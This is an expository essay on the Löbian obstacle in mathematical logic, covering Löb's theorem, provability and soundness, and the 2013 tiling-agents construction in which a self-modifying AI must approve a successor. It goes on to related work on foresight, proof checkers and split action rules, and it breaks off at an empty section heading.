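# The premises behind the Löbian obstacle, and what happens when each is dropped

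## Theories, proofs and why a theory cannot vouch for itself

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty for agents that act only on mathematical proof. Suppose such an agent could build a second agent, or rewrite its own program, and the new agent would reason from the same axioms by the same rules. To approve the plan, the first agent would have to prove that whatever the new agent proves is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out such a proof.

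Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. They wanted a design for an AI system that could rewrite itself many times and keep its goals, with each version able to justify the next. A later research proposal, *seeking collaborators*, raises the broader questions of which properties, including safety, an agent will preserve when it can modify itself, and when one intelligence can trust another. The logic behind the obstacle is decades older than these questions and does not involve agents.

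### Theories and their theorems

A formal theory is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence on the list is a theorem of T. The entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A computer can then check any proof. It can also list the theorems of T by running through all finite strings of symbols and printing the last line of every string that is a proof. Logicians call such a theory recursively enumerable.

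Listing a theory's theorems is weaker than deciding whether a given sentence φ is one. If φ is a theorem, it will eventually appear on the list, but if it is not, someone watching the list may wait forever without finding out. For any consistent theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, no program can correctly decide whether every given sentence is a theorem.

The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms fix how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave, and add the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them. Everything below holds for Peano arithmetic and for any consistent, recursively enumerable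 theory that extends it. It does not hold for every theory. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and a program can decide which. The set of all true sentences about the numbers is also complete, but no program can list it.

### Sentences about proofs

Arithmetic is about numbers, and a proof is a string of symbols. Kurt Gödel connected the two in 1931 with a code. Give each symbol a number, then combine the numbers of a whole string into a single one, in such a way that a machine can pass from string to number and back again. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of the sentence φ. Checking a proof is now a calculation, and arithmetic can express calculations, so there is a formula Proof(p, x) that is true exactly when p is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code x. The provability formula follows from it:

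Prov(x): there is a number p such that Proof(p, x).

Substituting ⌜φ⌝ for x gives a sentence of arithmetic, usually abbreviated □φ, that is true exactly when T proves φ. This sentence is in T's own language, and T may or may not prove it. The notation T ⊢ φ also means that T proves φ, but it is a statement about T made from outside T.

### Consistency and soundness

T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. We can write this in T's own language as ¬□(0 = 1), abbreviated Con(T).

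Soundness asks for more: every theorem of T must be true. One would like to write "everything T proves is true" as a single sentence of T, but Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out the true sentences of arithmetic. What one can write is a separate sentence for each φ:

□φ → φ.

This collection is the soundness schema, which includes consistency as a special case. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema gives "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T refutes 0 = 1, that amounts to Con(T).

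Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, carried out the whole proof within arithmetic in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. Besides consistency, their proof assumes only that T's axioms are mechanically recognisable and that T contains a fragment of Peano arithmetic that restricts induction to properties of the form "there is a number such that", followed by something a computer can check. Weakening Peano arithmetic a little therefore does not avoid the theorem.

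The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If this enlarged theory were inconsistent, Peano arithmetic would refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, although the new axiom is false. An agent that reasoned in it would never contradict itself, but would falsely believe that a proof of a contradiction exists in Peano arithmetic.

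### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent, in Peano arithmetic, to its own provability. Is it provable? Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered that it is, and proved something much more general at the suggestion of the paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin. In the form that matters for agents, Löb's theorem reads:

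If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any ψ. So T proves an instance of the soundness schema exactly when it also proves the corresponding φ, and the instance then adds nothing to what T proves.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open at the time, to show how odd this is. Even a mathematician with no idea whether the hypothesis was true would have been inclined to accept that if Peano arithmetic proves it, it is true. But if Peano arithmetic had proved that conditional, it would also have proved the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis was false, Peano arithmetic would have had a false theorem.

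The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a paradox that Löb printed at the end of the paper. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is what B states. So B is true, and hence A is true, whatever A is. No formula of arithmetic expresses "true", but one does express "provable". With "provable" in place of "true", the same argument works except for the step from "φ is provable" to φ, which the hypothesis of Löb's theorem supplies.

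The formal version needs a self-referring sentence. Gödel's diagonal lemma provides one: for any formula C(x) there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝). It also needs three facts about the provability formula, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- *Necessitation*: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify by calculation that it is one.
- *Distribution*: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone with a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half can join them into a proof of the second half.
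- *Provable implies provably provable*: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, except that T itself now proves that it holds.

Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The proof below spells out the steps of the one in *Provability Logic*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. T proves each line.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma. L is the sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".
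2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation, from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distribution once more.
5. □L → □□L, because provable implies provably provable.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
8. L, since line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □L, by necessitation.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

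The proof does not use the supposition until line 7. Without it, for every φ, true or false, T proves that if L is provable then φ is provable. One instance of the soundness schema is enough to turn this conditional into a proof of φ.

When φ is 0 = 1, the soundness schema gives the instance "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If T proves this instance, then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. So no consistent theory of the kind in question proves its own soundness schema. This argument also gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the instance is equivalent to Con(T). A different theory can prove the soundness schema of T. For example, adding the schema to T as new axioms gives a stronger theory that proves every instance of it. But Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger theory, so if that theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own soundness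 schema.

### What would have to give way

An agent can endorse its own reasoning in general only if some step of the derivation is blocked. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four ingredients, the sentence L and the three derivability conditions, and looks for them in the logics that philosophers use for knowledge and belief. In S5, the most prominent logic of knowledge, □ means "the agent knows", and □φ → φ is an axiom because nobody can know a falsehood. Once the language allows a sentence like L, the derivation works for every φ, and the agent knows everything, including 0 = 1. Ahrenbach concludes that one of the axioms must be dropped, because an agent with roughly human powers of expression will be able to form L.

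A designer of logics of knowledge can choose axioms in this way, but a theory that includes Peano arithmetic and uses the standard provability formula leaves no choice, because the diagonal lemma and all three conditions are provable. One can still change the formula. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser wrote one that is true of φ when φ has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. If T is consistent, Rosser's formula and the standard one are true of exactly the same sentences. Yet T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, because T has a proof that 0 ≠ 1 and can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 has a smaller code number. This offers little reassurance, since even an inconsistent theory could have a proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number, and Rosser's formula would not count it.

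### A proof in hand and a proof somewhere

It would be easy to conclude from Löb's theorem that T cannot rely on its own proofs at all, but it can rely on any proof that someone produces. Fix a particular number p. Either p is the code of a proof of φ, in which case T proves φ by going through that very proof, or it is not, in which case T can calculate that it is not. Both ways T proves

Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

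Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection and traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938. T proves the principle for each number p separately. Unless T already proves φ, it cannot prove the single sentence that covers every case, "if *there is* a p that codes a proof of φ, then φ". The separate proofs cannot all be combined into one, because a proof is finite and there are infinitely many cases. T's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for being a proof of 0 = 1. That element does not code a real proof, but T cannot rule it out.

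Artemov goes further and argues that the slogan "no theory can prove its own consistency" is false. Peano arithmetic proves of each number that it is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. A single procedure constructs all these proofs, and Peano arithmetic also proves that this procedure never fails. Artemov holds that this is a proof of consistency in the sense David Hilbert intended in the 1920s. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) accepts the mathematics, attributes this interpretation to Artemov, and focuses on the uses of such procedures in proof theory. The dispute over Hilbert's meaning does not affect the soundness schema, because Artemov does not contest Gödel's theorem and his result does not make the general sentence □φ → φ any more provable.

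The difference between the two kinds of trust can create a lot of extra work for an agent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and looks for proofs on its behalf. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that A is provable but cannot infer A from that. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Sometimes this is not feasible, because the proof may be astronomically long even when there is a short proof that it exists. A machine that is still deciding whether to build the assistant is in a worse position, because there is no proof to check yet.

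## An agent that builds another agent: the 2013 construction

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treats a program that rewrites itself as a special case of an agent that builds another agent. If a parent builds a successor that takes over the parent's hardware, the parent has modified itself. Most rewrites should leave most of a program unchanged, so the paper concentrates on successors that closely resemble their parents. A design "tiles" if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, which approve such successors in turn, like a repeating pattern on a floor.

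In the paper's example, two registers in a computer must hold numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. A correct pair earns $20, leaving the registers alone earns $0, and a wrong pair costs $1,000. The answer is 2 and 6. Let G, the goal, be the sentence "the registers hold two numbers with sum 8 and product 12".

Both agents reason in the same theory T and follow the same action rule: do b only after proving in T that b achieves G. If b stands for the sentence "the agent does b", the rule requires a proof of

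b → G.

An agent with access to the registers can easily follow this rule. It calculates that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, concludes that writing 2 and 6 achieves G, and writes them. Suppose the parent instead leaves the puzzle to a successor. Building the successor is also an action, so the parent must first prove that building it achieves G.

With a puzzle this small, the parent could find the answer itself and check that the successor will find it too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an argument that also works when the parent does not know the answer, since a successor is most useful when it can solve problems that its parent cannot. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), which announced later work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail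 would already be as smart as the successor. The parent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms. In the 2013 paper, it is allowed to prove things about every action the successor might take, but not to work out in advance which one it will take.

### The null outcome

The parent faces a minor difficulty even before Löb's theorem becomes relevant. It can tell from the successor's code that the successor will not write to the registers without a proof, but not that the successor will ever find one, because that depends on whether the puzzle has a solution and whether the search reaches it. If the search fails, the registers stay unchanged and G is false. So the parent cannot prove that building the successor achieves G, even if it can rely on every proof the successor finds.

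Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deal with this by naming the outcome that results if the successor never acts. They call it the null outcome, written ∅, and assume that it is harmless. The action rule now requires a proof of

b → (∅ or G).

In the example, an agent must prove that its action will lead to $20 or $0, not to a loss of $1,000. The successor also follows the weaker rule, since it may want to build its own successor and would otherwise run into the same difficulty.

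The weaker rule keeps agents from doing damage but does not ensure that anyone solves the puzzle, and it allows a parent to build a successor that never does anything. It also depends on the environment. If leaving the registers alone cost $1,000 too, "∅ or G" would no longer describe an acceptable result.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, generalize the null outcome to a fallback policy, which specifies what the agent does after each possible observation if it has no better proposal. The agent departs from this policy only when it has a proof that another action has at least as high an expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of the results). The simplest fallback is to do nothing, which is "at least unlikely to destroy the world". When such an agent builds a successor, it must also show that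 the successor's fallback policy is no worse than its own.

### The derivation

Let S be the sentence "the parent builds the successor", and let OK mean "∅ or G". The letter b now ranges over the successor's possible actions, and □ means "T proves", as before. The parent can approve the successor only if T proves each of these lines.

1. S → for every action b: if the successor does b, then □(b → OK).
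2. For every action b: □(b → OK) → (b → OK).
3. S → for every action b: b → OK.
4. S → if the successor does nothing, then ∅.
5. S → OK.

The parent gets line 1 by reading the successor's code, and does not need to understand how the successor thinks. In one version of the design, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff divide an agent into a part that proposes actions together with proofs and a part that checks the proofs. The agent acts only after the checker has accepted a proof, so the parent only has to understand the checker. Line 1 still holds even if the proposing part is far cleverer than the parent or full of mistakes.

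Line 2 lets the parent infer "b is OK" from "the successor has proved that b is OK". Lines 1 and 2 together imply line 3, that whatever the successor does will be OK. Line 4 describes the environment and what happens if the successor does nothing. Since the successor either does something or does nothing, line 5 follows, and this is the proof that the parent's own action rule requires.

T can prove lines 1 and 4, and the other steps except line 2 are elementary logic. Line 2 is the problem because it consists of instances of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance for an action b only if it already proves b → OK.

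This causes no trouble for the action "write 2 and 6", because T can prove by calculation that the action is OK. But the parent also needs line 2 for "write 1 and 1". Since that action loses $1,000, T can prove that it is OK only by proving that the successor will not take it. An outsider who believes that T is consistent can conclude that the successor will not take it, because a consistent theory has no proof that 1 + 1 = 8. The parent cannot use this argument, because T cannot prove its own consistency. So the parent cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof that 1 + 1 = 8. It could rule this out by following the successor's whole search in advance, but then it would be foreseeing the successor's actions.

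Adding line 2 to T as an axiom would not help, because T would then prove that *every* action open to the successor is OK, including the ones that lose $1,000. Fallenstein and Soares reach the same result in their version. If T proved the soundness statement the parent needs, it would also prove that every available action is at least as good as the new fallback policy, which would make the fallback the worst policy.

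Their proof assumes that the action really does install the successor, that the successor's fallback policy is good enough, and that the parent's theory proves the soundness schema of the successor's theory. The first two assumptions concern the environment and can hold without difficulty, but the third fails if the two theories are the same. Their agent can be uncertain about its environment and assign probabilities to what it will observe, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because it still relies on proof to judge its successor.

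People who accept the parent's design reason that it acts only on proofs in T and that what T proves is true, so its actions will be acceptable. The parent cannot use this argument. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to be able to justify a successor of its own design by the same argument that its designers used to justify the agent.

### The seven premises

The derivation depends on seven premises. The table gives the lines at which each one matters and how the 2013 paper treats it.

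| Premise | Where it enters | In the 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent's beliefs are the theorems of a recursively enumerable theory that includes arithmetic, with provability defined in the standard way | Line 2: Löb's theorem applies to it | Mostly implicit |
| 2. Parent and successor use the same theory | Line 2: the proofs that the parent must rely on are proofs in its own theory | Stated, as part of the similarity between agents |
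| 3. An agent acts only when it has proved that the action achieves the goal | Line 1 for the successor, line 5 for the parent | Stated, as the "criterion of action" |
| 4. The goal is a single fixed sentence, shared by parent and successor | Line 5: the OK that the parent needs is the OK that the successor proves | Sharing stated, fixity implicit |
| 5. The agent satisfices, so any outcome in which the goal sentence is true is good enough | Lines 1 and 5: neither agent has to show that its action is the best one | Stated |
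| 6. The parent cannot foresee the successor's particular actions | Line 1: it speaks of "every action b" | Stated, as the Vingean principle |
| 7. Building a successor is judged by the same rule as any other action | Line 5: the parent has to prove it | Stated, as the naturalistic principle |

The naturalistic principle, premise 7, says that an agent should regard itself as part of the world. Its actions can change its own code like anything else in the world, and it has no separate rule for changes to itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff think that separate rules could also be unsafe, because an agent forbidden to change itself in some way might build an outside machine to make the change for it.

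They trace the obstacle to the combination of unforeseen actions, similar successors and one rule for all actions, a shorter list than the one in the table. Unforeseen actions are premise 6, and the single rule is premise 7. "Similar successors" covers both premise 2 and half of premise 4, since a similar agent has the same theory and the same goal. Keeping the theory and the goal separate is useful because a designer can change either one without the other.

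Premises 3 and 5 appear in the paper's set-up but not in its diagnosis. They describe the kind of agent under study, so there was less reason to count them among the causes. But someone trying to avoid the obstacle can change the action rule just as they can change the successor's theory.

The paper uses ordinary first-order theories, whose theorems a program can list, but doesn't emphasize this property. Weaver makes this requirement explicit by asking for a "recursively axiomatized" system that can express the claims of Peano arithmetic. An agent that derives its beliefs from fixed axioms by fixed rules meets this condition automatically, but one that holds beliefs with degrees of confidence, or later withdraws some of them, may not.

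Two recent papers on self-improving AI mention the Löbian obstacle alongside Rice's theorem, which is easy to confuse with it. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) adapts this kind of result to a base agent and a proposed change to it, and lists the Löbian obstacle as related work. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent has to judge only the one successor it picks, not arbitrary programs. It can read the successor's code and knows the design because it is the parent's own. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives both results as barriers to self-improvement, but its description of the obstacle as "forbidding full certification of a structural successor" is too broad. A parent with a suitable stronger theory could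 prove line 2 for a successor that uses T, and the derivation would then go through.

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions the joint assumption of premises 1 and 3 that an agent can use its confidence in T only if that confidence is a theorem. According to the post, anyone who reasons in a logic already believes, from outside the logic, that its proofs lead to truths. This belief applies to the logic's proofs whatever their source, so a parent can rely on its successor's proofs without proving that T is sound.

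A commenter on the post asked what the agent would then do differently. If the outside belief has no effect on the agent's actions, the parent still cannot get past line 2. If it does have an effect, it works like an extra axiom, and the parent is reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus the soundness of T. It can now approve a successor that reasons in T, but not one that shares its extra belief. The post's author replied that an agent whose job is to produce proofs in T does not need the extra belief. This is true of an assistant that only looks for proofs, but a successor that has to approve its own successors does need the belief, so the proposal does not give a design that tiles. The commenter also pointed out that the solutions in the 2013 paper change both the logic and the conditions under which agents act, and blamed the trouble on a naive assumption about how the two are connected.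 On that reading, premise 3 deserves as much attention as the three demands in the paper's diagnosis.

### What a solution should provide

Getting one parent to approve one successor would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They want four things from a solution.

*Indefinite tiling* means that the sequence of agents should be able to continue without end. If each approval used up some of a limited supply of trust, the design would stop working after some number of generations. The paper's partial solutions meet this requirement by changing the theory or the goal.

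*Coherent belief in general statements* requires that an agent believe "for every n, A(n)" if it has proved that, for every number n, it can prove A(n). An agent that has such a proof and still does not accept the general statement lacks confidence in its own proofs. The requirement does not cover the more common case in which an agent can prove each instance but has not proved that it can. Weaver's example is the claim that the first n digits of π do not contain a hundred 9s in a row. A computer can check this for any particular n, but there may be no common reason why it holds for all of them, so an agent that does not believe the general claim is being careful.

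An agent should trust itself enough to act on A today if it knows that it could prove A, or that it will have proved A by tomorrow. Without this trust, it can't act on A in cases like Weaver's, where a proof is known to exist but is too long to carry out.

*Trust in outside systems that run the same reasoning.* An agent should be able to use the results of another machine that reasons in T without rechecking each proof, as people use a calculator. This follows naturally from premise 7. If an agent is part of the world, its own processor is one physical system among others, and it is hard to see why the agent should trust a calculation done there more than the same calculation done on another machine.

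Weaver notes that the last two demands amount to the soundness schema. Indefinite tiling requires less, because each agent only has to approve the next one. A chain of agents might do this even if none of them has confidence in its own theory.

The demand for coherent belief in general statements looks weaker than the soundness schema, because it only requires that whenever T proves one statement, T also proves another. T does not have to prove any conditional of the form □φ → φ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask whether any theory can be designed to meet this demand. Weaver proves that no consistent, recursively enumerable theory that includes Peano arithmetic can meet it as stated.

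To prove this, let A(g) be "g is not the code of a proof in T of 0 = 1". If a number g is not the code of such a proof, a calculation shows this, so T proves A(g). If g is the code of such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). Either way, T proves A(g). This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves "for every g, T proves A(g)". If T met the demand, it would then prove "for every g, A(g)". But that is the statement that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove it.

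In Weaver's case, T proves that every instance of the general statement has a proof in T, but the general statement itself has no proof there. More time or memory would therefore not help the agent, whereas a larger computer might produce a proof that is known to exist but is very long. A solution has to weaken the demand for a proof of the general statement in T, or meet it in some form that involves more than one theory.

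### What the model is for

Yudkowsky announced a draft of the paper in a forum post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he described its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The paper uses first-order logic because logicians have already developed many tools for theories that describe their own proofs. Yudkowsky grants in the post that this logic is a poor fit for most of the real world outside a computer chip.

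The post's case for proof is that small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of a catastrophic error, the chance of avoiding all such errors over a thousand rewrites is only about 37%. Testing a new version on sample problems can leave a risk of this kind at every step, and may not reveal damage to the code that represents the agent's goals. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the thousandth proof is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky suggests that something like mathematical reasoning may therefore suit certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, within the predictable environment of a chip. The argument depends on the axioms describing the chip and the goal correctly, since a mistake there would carry over into every later version.

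Yudkowsky compares the model to a theoretical machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Describing that machine is a long way from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But someone who could not describe it even in theory would be confused about chess and have no hope of building a player with limited resources. Similarly, someone who cannot say how an agent with unlimited resources should approve its successor is not ready to build a stable self-modifying AI. He adds that nobody can be certain the comparison holds.

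One commenter doubted that this model was a better place to start than many others. A self-improving AI might resemble a national economy, or a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions based on which settings win more games. If very many models are equally plausible, work on any one of them is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that research on a hard question has to begin with some formal attempt, because only then can people say exactly what the attempt fails to do. A list of five important properties that the tiling design lacks would count as progress, and the paper was presented with that aim.

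This answer justifies a first attempt, but it does not show that the obstacle will still arise once the agent no longer relies on formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares agree that reasoning about the environment through formal logic is unrealistic, but they give two reasons for starting there. First, logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expect a self-improving system to use it whenever it needs very high confidence in some property of its next version. Second, they expect similar difficulties outside formal proof. They give the example of a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, which turned out to allow almost the same argument for putting off a task forever as systems based on proof. MIRI makes a narrower claim in its announcement. It considers real agents unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but recommends such proofs as the best model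 then available of how an agent reasons about a successor without predicting its actions in detail.

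## Successors that can be checked in advance or judged by a special rule

The parent in the register puzzle got stuck because it had to vouch for every action its successor might take. Suppose we drop premise 6 and let the parent look ahead. The successor searches for proofs in a fixed order, so the parent can run the same search first. It finds that the successor will prove that writing 2 and 6 is OK and then write them.

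The parent now has the proof itself, and because both agents use T, it can repeat every step in its own theory. T proves each of these lines:

1. S → the successor writes 2 and 6, by running the successor's program.
2. The successor writes 2 and 6 → OK, by repeating the successor's proof.
3. S → OK.

The parent does not need the soundness schema, because no line of the argument moves from "T proves it" to "it is true". T can always rely on a particular proof that someone produces, and here the parent has produced the proof in advance. "Write 1 and 1" causes no trouble either, since the parent has calculated that the successor will not do it.

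### What foresight costs

The logic allows a parent to predict its successor's actions, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out because a parent that could do so would have little use for a successor. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with the chess program Deep Blue. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So people who write a chess program stronger than themselves give up the ability to predict its moves unaided, even as they grow more confident that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the novelist Vinge's remark that writers face the same difficulty whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own.

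A reader of the first entry objected that a person with enough time could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is right, so the principle depends on time limits. A parent with a year to spare may be able to predict a successor that must answer within a second. But by then the parent has found the answer itself, and the successor only repeats it. Such a successor may still be useful if it is faster or uses fewer resources, but it cannot solve a problem that was too hard for its parent.

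*A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* needs only partial foresight. In its example, an agent A plays a game in rounds and wants to play as many as possible. Each round brings a new problem and a limit on computing steps. A hands the problem to a helper, B, which looks for a proof of the answer in Peano arithmetic, returns the answer and names A as the player for the next round. Since A ignores the problem when it chooses B, Peano arithmetic can prove that A will choose the same B every time. Peano arithmetic plus the statement that it is consistent can prove that B wins every round. Nobody has to work out B's answers in advance, but the approach relies on knowing that the same two agents will play every round, so neither design ever improves.

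Even a parent much cleverer than its successor may not know what the successor will see. If the successor has n yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ patterns of readings, and the parent must work out and check a response to each. With 20 sensors there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. At one second per response, the parent would need about twelve days, and the successor would use only one of the responses. Ten more sensors would raise the time to 34 years. If the successor reads its 20 sensors twice before it finishes, there are 2⁴⁰ sequences of readings, or about 1.1 trillion. The parent can avoid checking each case separately by proving something about all readings at once, but then it no longer sees each proof, and it needs the soundness schema again.

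Foresight becomes impractical when there are many sensors, but a thermostat with three switches has only eight patterns, and a parent can check them all. The Deep Blue argument is more damaging because it applies however few sensors there are. It rules out foresight as a general method of self-improvement, where the next version is meant to solve problems that the current one cannot. Foresight is also not the only way to get agents to tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility instead of looking for proofs.

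### Keeping the parent in charge

Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, so the parent can let the successor decide what to do and check each proof when the successor wants to act. The successor may be far cleverer than the parent and may respond to readings that nobody foresaw, but the parent has an actual proof before the successor does anything.

The drawback is that the parent must keep running, because it has to approve every action the successor takes. A successor on Mars would have to wait for a signal to travel to Earth and back before each action. If the parent's hardware fails, the successor can do nothing. The successor also cannot take over the parent's job, because to approve a new checker in advance, the parent would have to trust proofs that nobody has seen yet.

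Programmers are now building systems of this kind. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes self-modifying programs in which an untrusted proposer, such as a language model, submits each change with evidence, and a small trusted checker accepts or refuses it. The main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules users can change while it is running. Each change must come with a proof, checked in Lean, that it extends the interpreter without altering what it already does. One accepted change lets a number be used as a command, so that "2 3 4" multiplies the three numbers and gives 24, while 1 + 2 still gives 3. The checker refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

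The interpreter has several levels, and a program can change the standard that a checker applies only if the checker one level up approves. The small program that verifies the Lean proofs stays fixed and trusted throughout. A fixed verifier works well for an interpreter, but it is not enough for a parent that hands over everything, including the checking. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares designed also checks proofs before it acts, but it ran into the Löbian obstacle when it had to approve a second agent with its own verifier.

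The assistant that Weaver imagines only proves theorems and never acts. To let the parent rely on the assistant's reports without rechecking each proof, Weaver suggests that whenever the parent accepts a sentence A as a licence for some action, it should also accept □A. This changes the action rule but adds no axiom to T, so it does not run into Löb's theorem. If T is sound, the parent will never act on a false A, because T proves □A only when A has a proof.

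The change does not cover every case in which the parent should be able to act. The parent might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half, and the combined statement does not license the action, even though each half would. Deleting every □ before deciding whether a sentence is a licence is not a safe fix, because it can turn a theorem into a falsehood. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1". Weaver therefore uses a broader kind of licence, based on what a reasoner is entitled to assert.

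Both arrangements also make an implicit exception to premise 7, since neither requires a proof of OK for setting up the helper. If they did, the parent would have to prove in advance that the actions it later approves, on the basis of proofs in T, will be OK. That would require trusting its own future proofs, which takes the soundness schema. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that leaves its code alone makes the same kind of choice as one that rewrites it, since either way the agent settles which program will make its next decision. Weaver's machine avoids the difficulty because it needs a licence only for certain actions, and building the assistant is not one of them.

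### One rule for outside actions and another for internal changes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider making the exception openly, with an action rule in two parts. The agent does b only after proving in T that b is *acceptable*, which means that b meets both of these conditions:

- If b is an outside action, then b → OK.
- If b is an internal change, then b → for every action b′ available afterwards: if the agent does b′, then □(b′ is acceptable).

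The definition of "acceptable" mentions itself, but only inside □, and the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that behaves this way.

Under the ordinary rule, the parent needs the soundness schema to get from "the successor has proved that b′ is OK" to "b′ is OK". Under the split rule, it doesn't need that step, because the second condition requires only that the successor's actions have proofs, so the parent never proves that rewriting itself will lead to a good result.

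Someone outside the system who believes that T is sound can supply the missing step. If everything T proves is true, then each change leads to an agent that takes only acceptable actions, so every outside action along the chain is acceptable. The designers can make this argument before they switch on the first agent, but none of the agents can make it.

*Working through a small tiling result* tests the same idea on a smaller problem. A program must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Every program in the chain of successors must say yes to the chocolate. The first design accepts a successor if it can prove that every chain starting from that successor will always take the chocolate. It cannot accept a copy of itself, because it would need to prove that any program with such a proof behaves well, including programs that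 refuse chocolate. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then prove a falsehood.

The second design counts a program as good if it takes the chocolate and has a proof, for every successor it accepts, that the successor is good in the same sense. This design accepts its own copy and the first design. It still rejects a program that requires only a proof that a proof exists, so it has gained no general trust in its own theory. The post calls the method brittle because its author had to add a layer of provability by hand at exactly the right place. The problem also separates outside actions from internal changes in advance, because the chocolate and the successor come up in separate questions.

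The split rule allows successors that are not exact copies of their parents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example is a successor that adds a goal B to G and takes outside actions only after proving that they lead to ∅ or to both G and B. Any such proof can be turned into a proof that the action leads to ∅ or G, so the successor's actions pass the parent's test. The same is true of the agents that this successor goes on to approve, and Löb's theorem lets T prove this for the whole chain at once.

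However, the extra goal may make the successor useless. If B is "the first register holds 5", nothing can achieve both goals, since 5 times 3 is 15. The successor would never write anything, yet the parent could still approve it. This is a weakness of satisficing, and the ordinary rule also allows idle successors. If the successor instead acted on proofs of "G *or* B", it might achieve B without G, and the parent would have no reason to accept it.

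### Drawing the line between inside and outside

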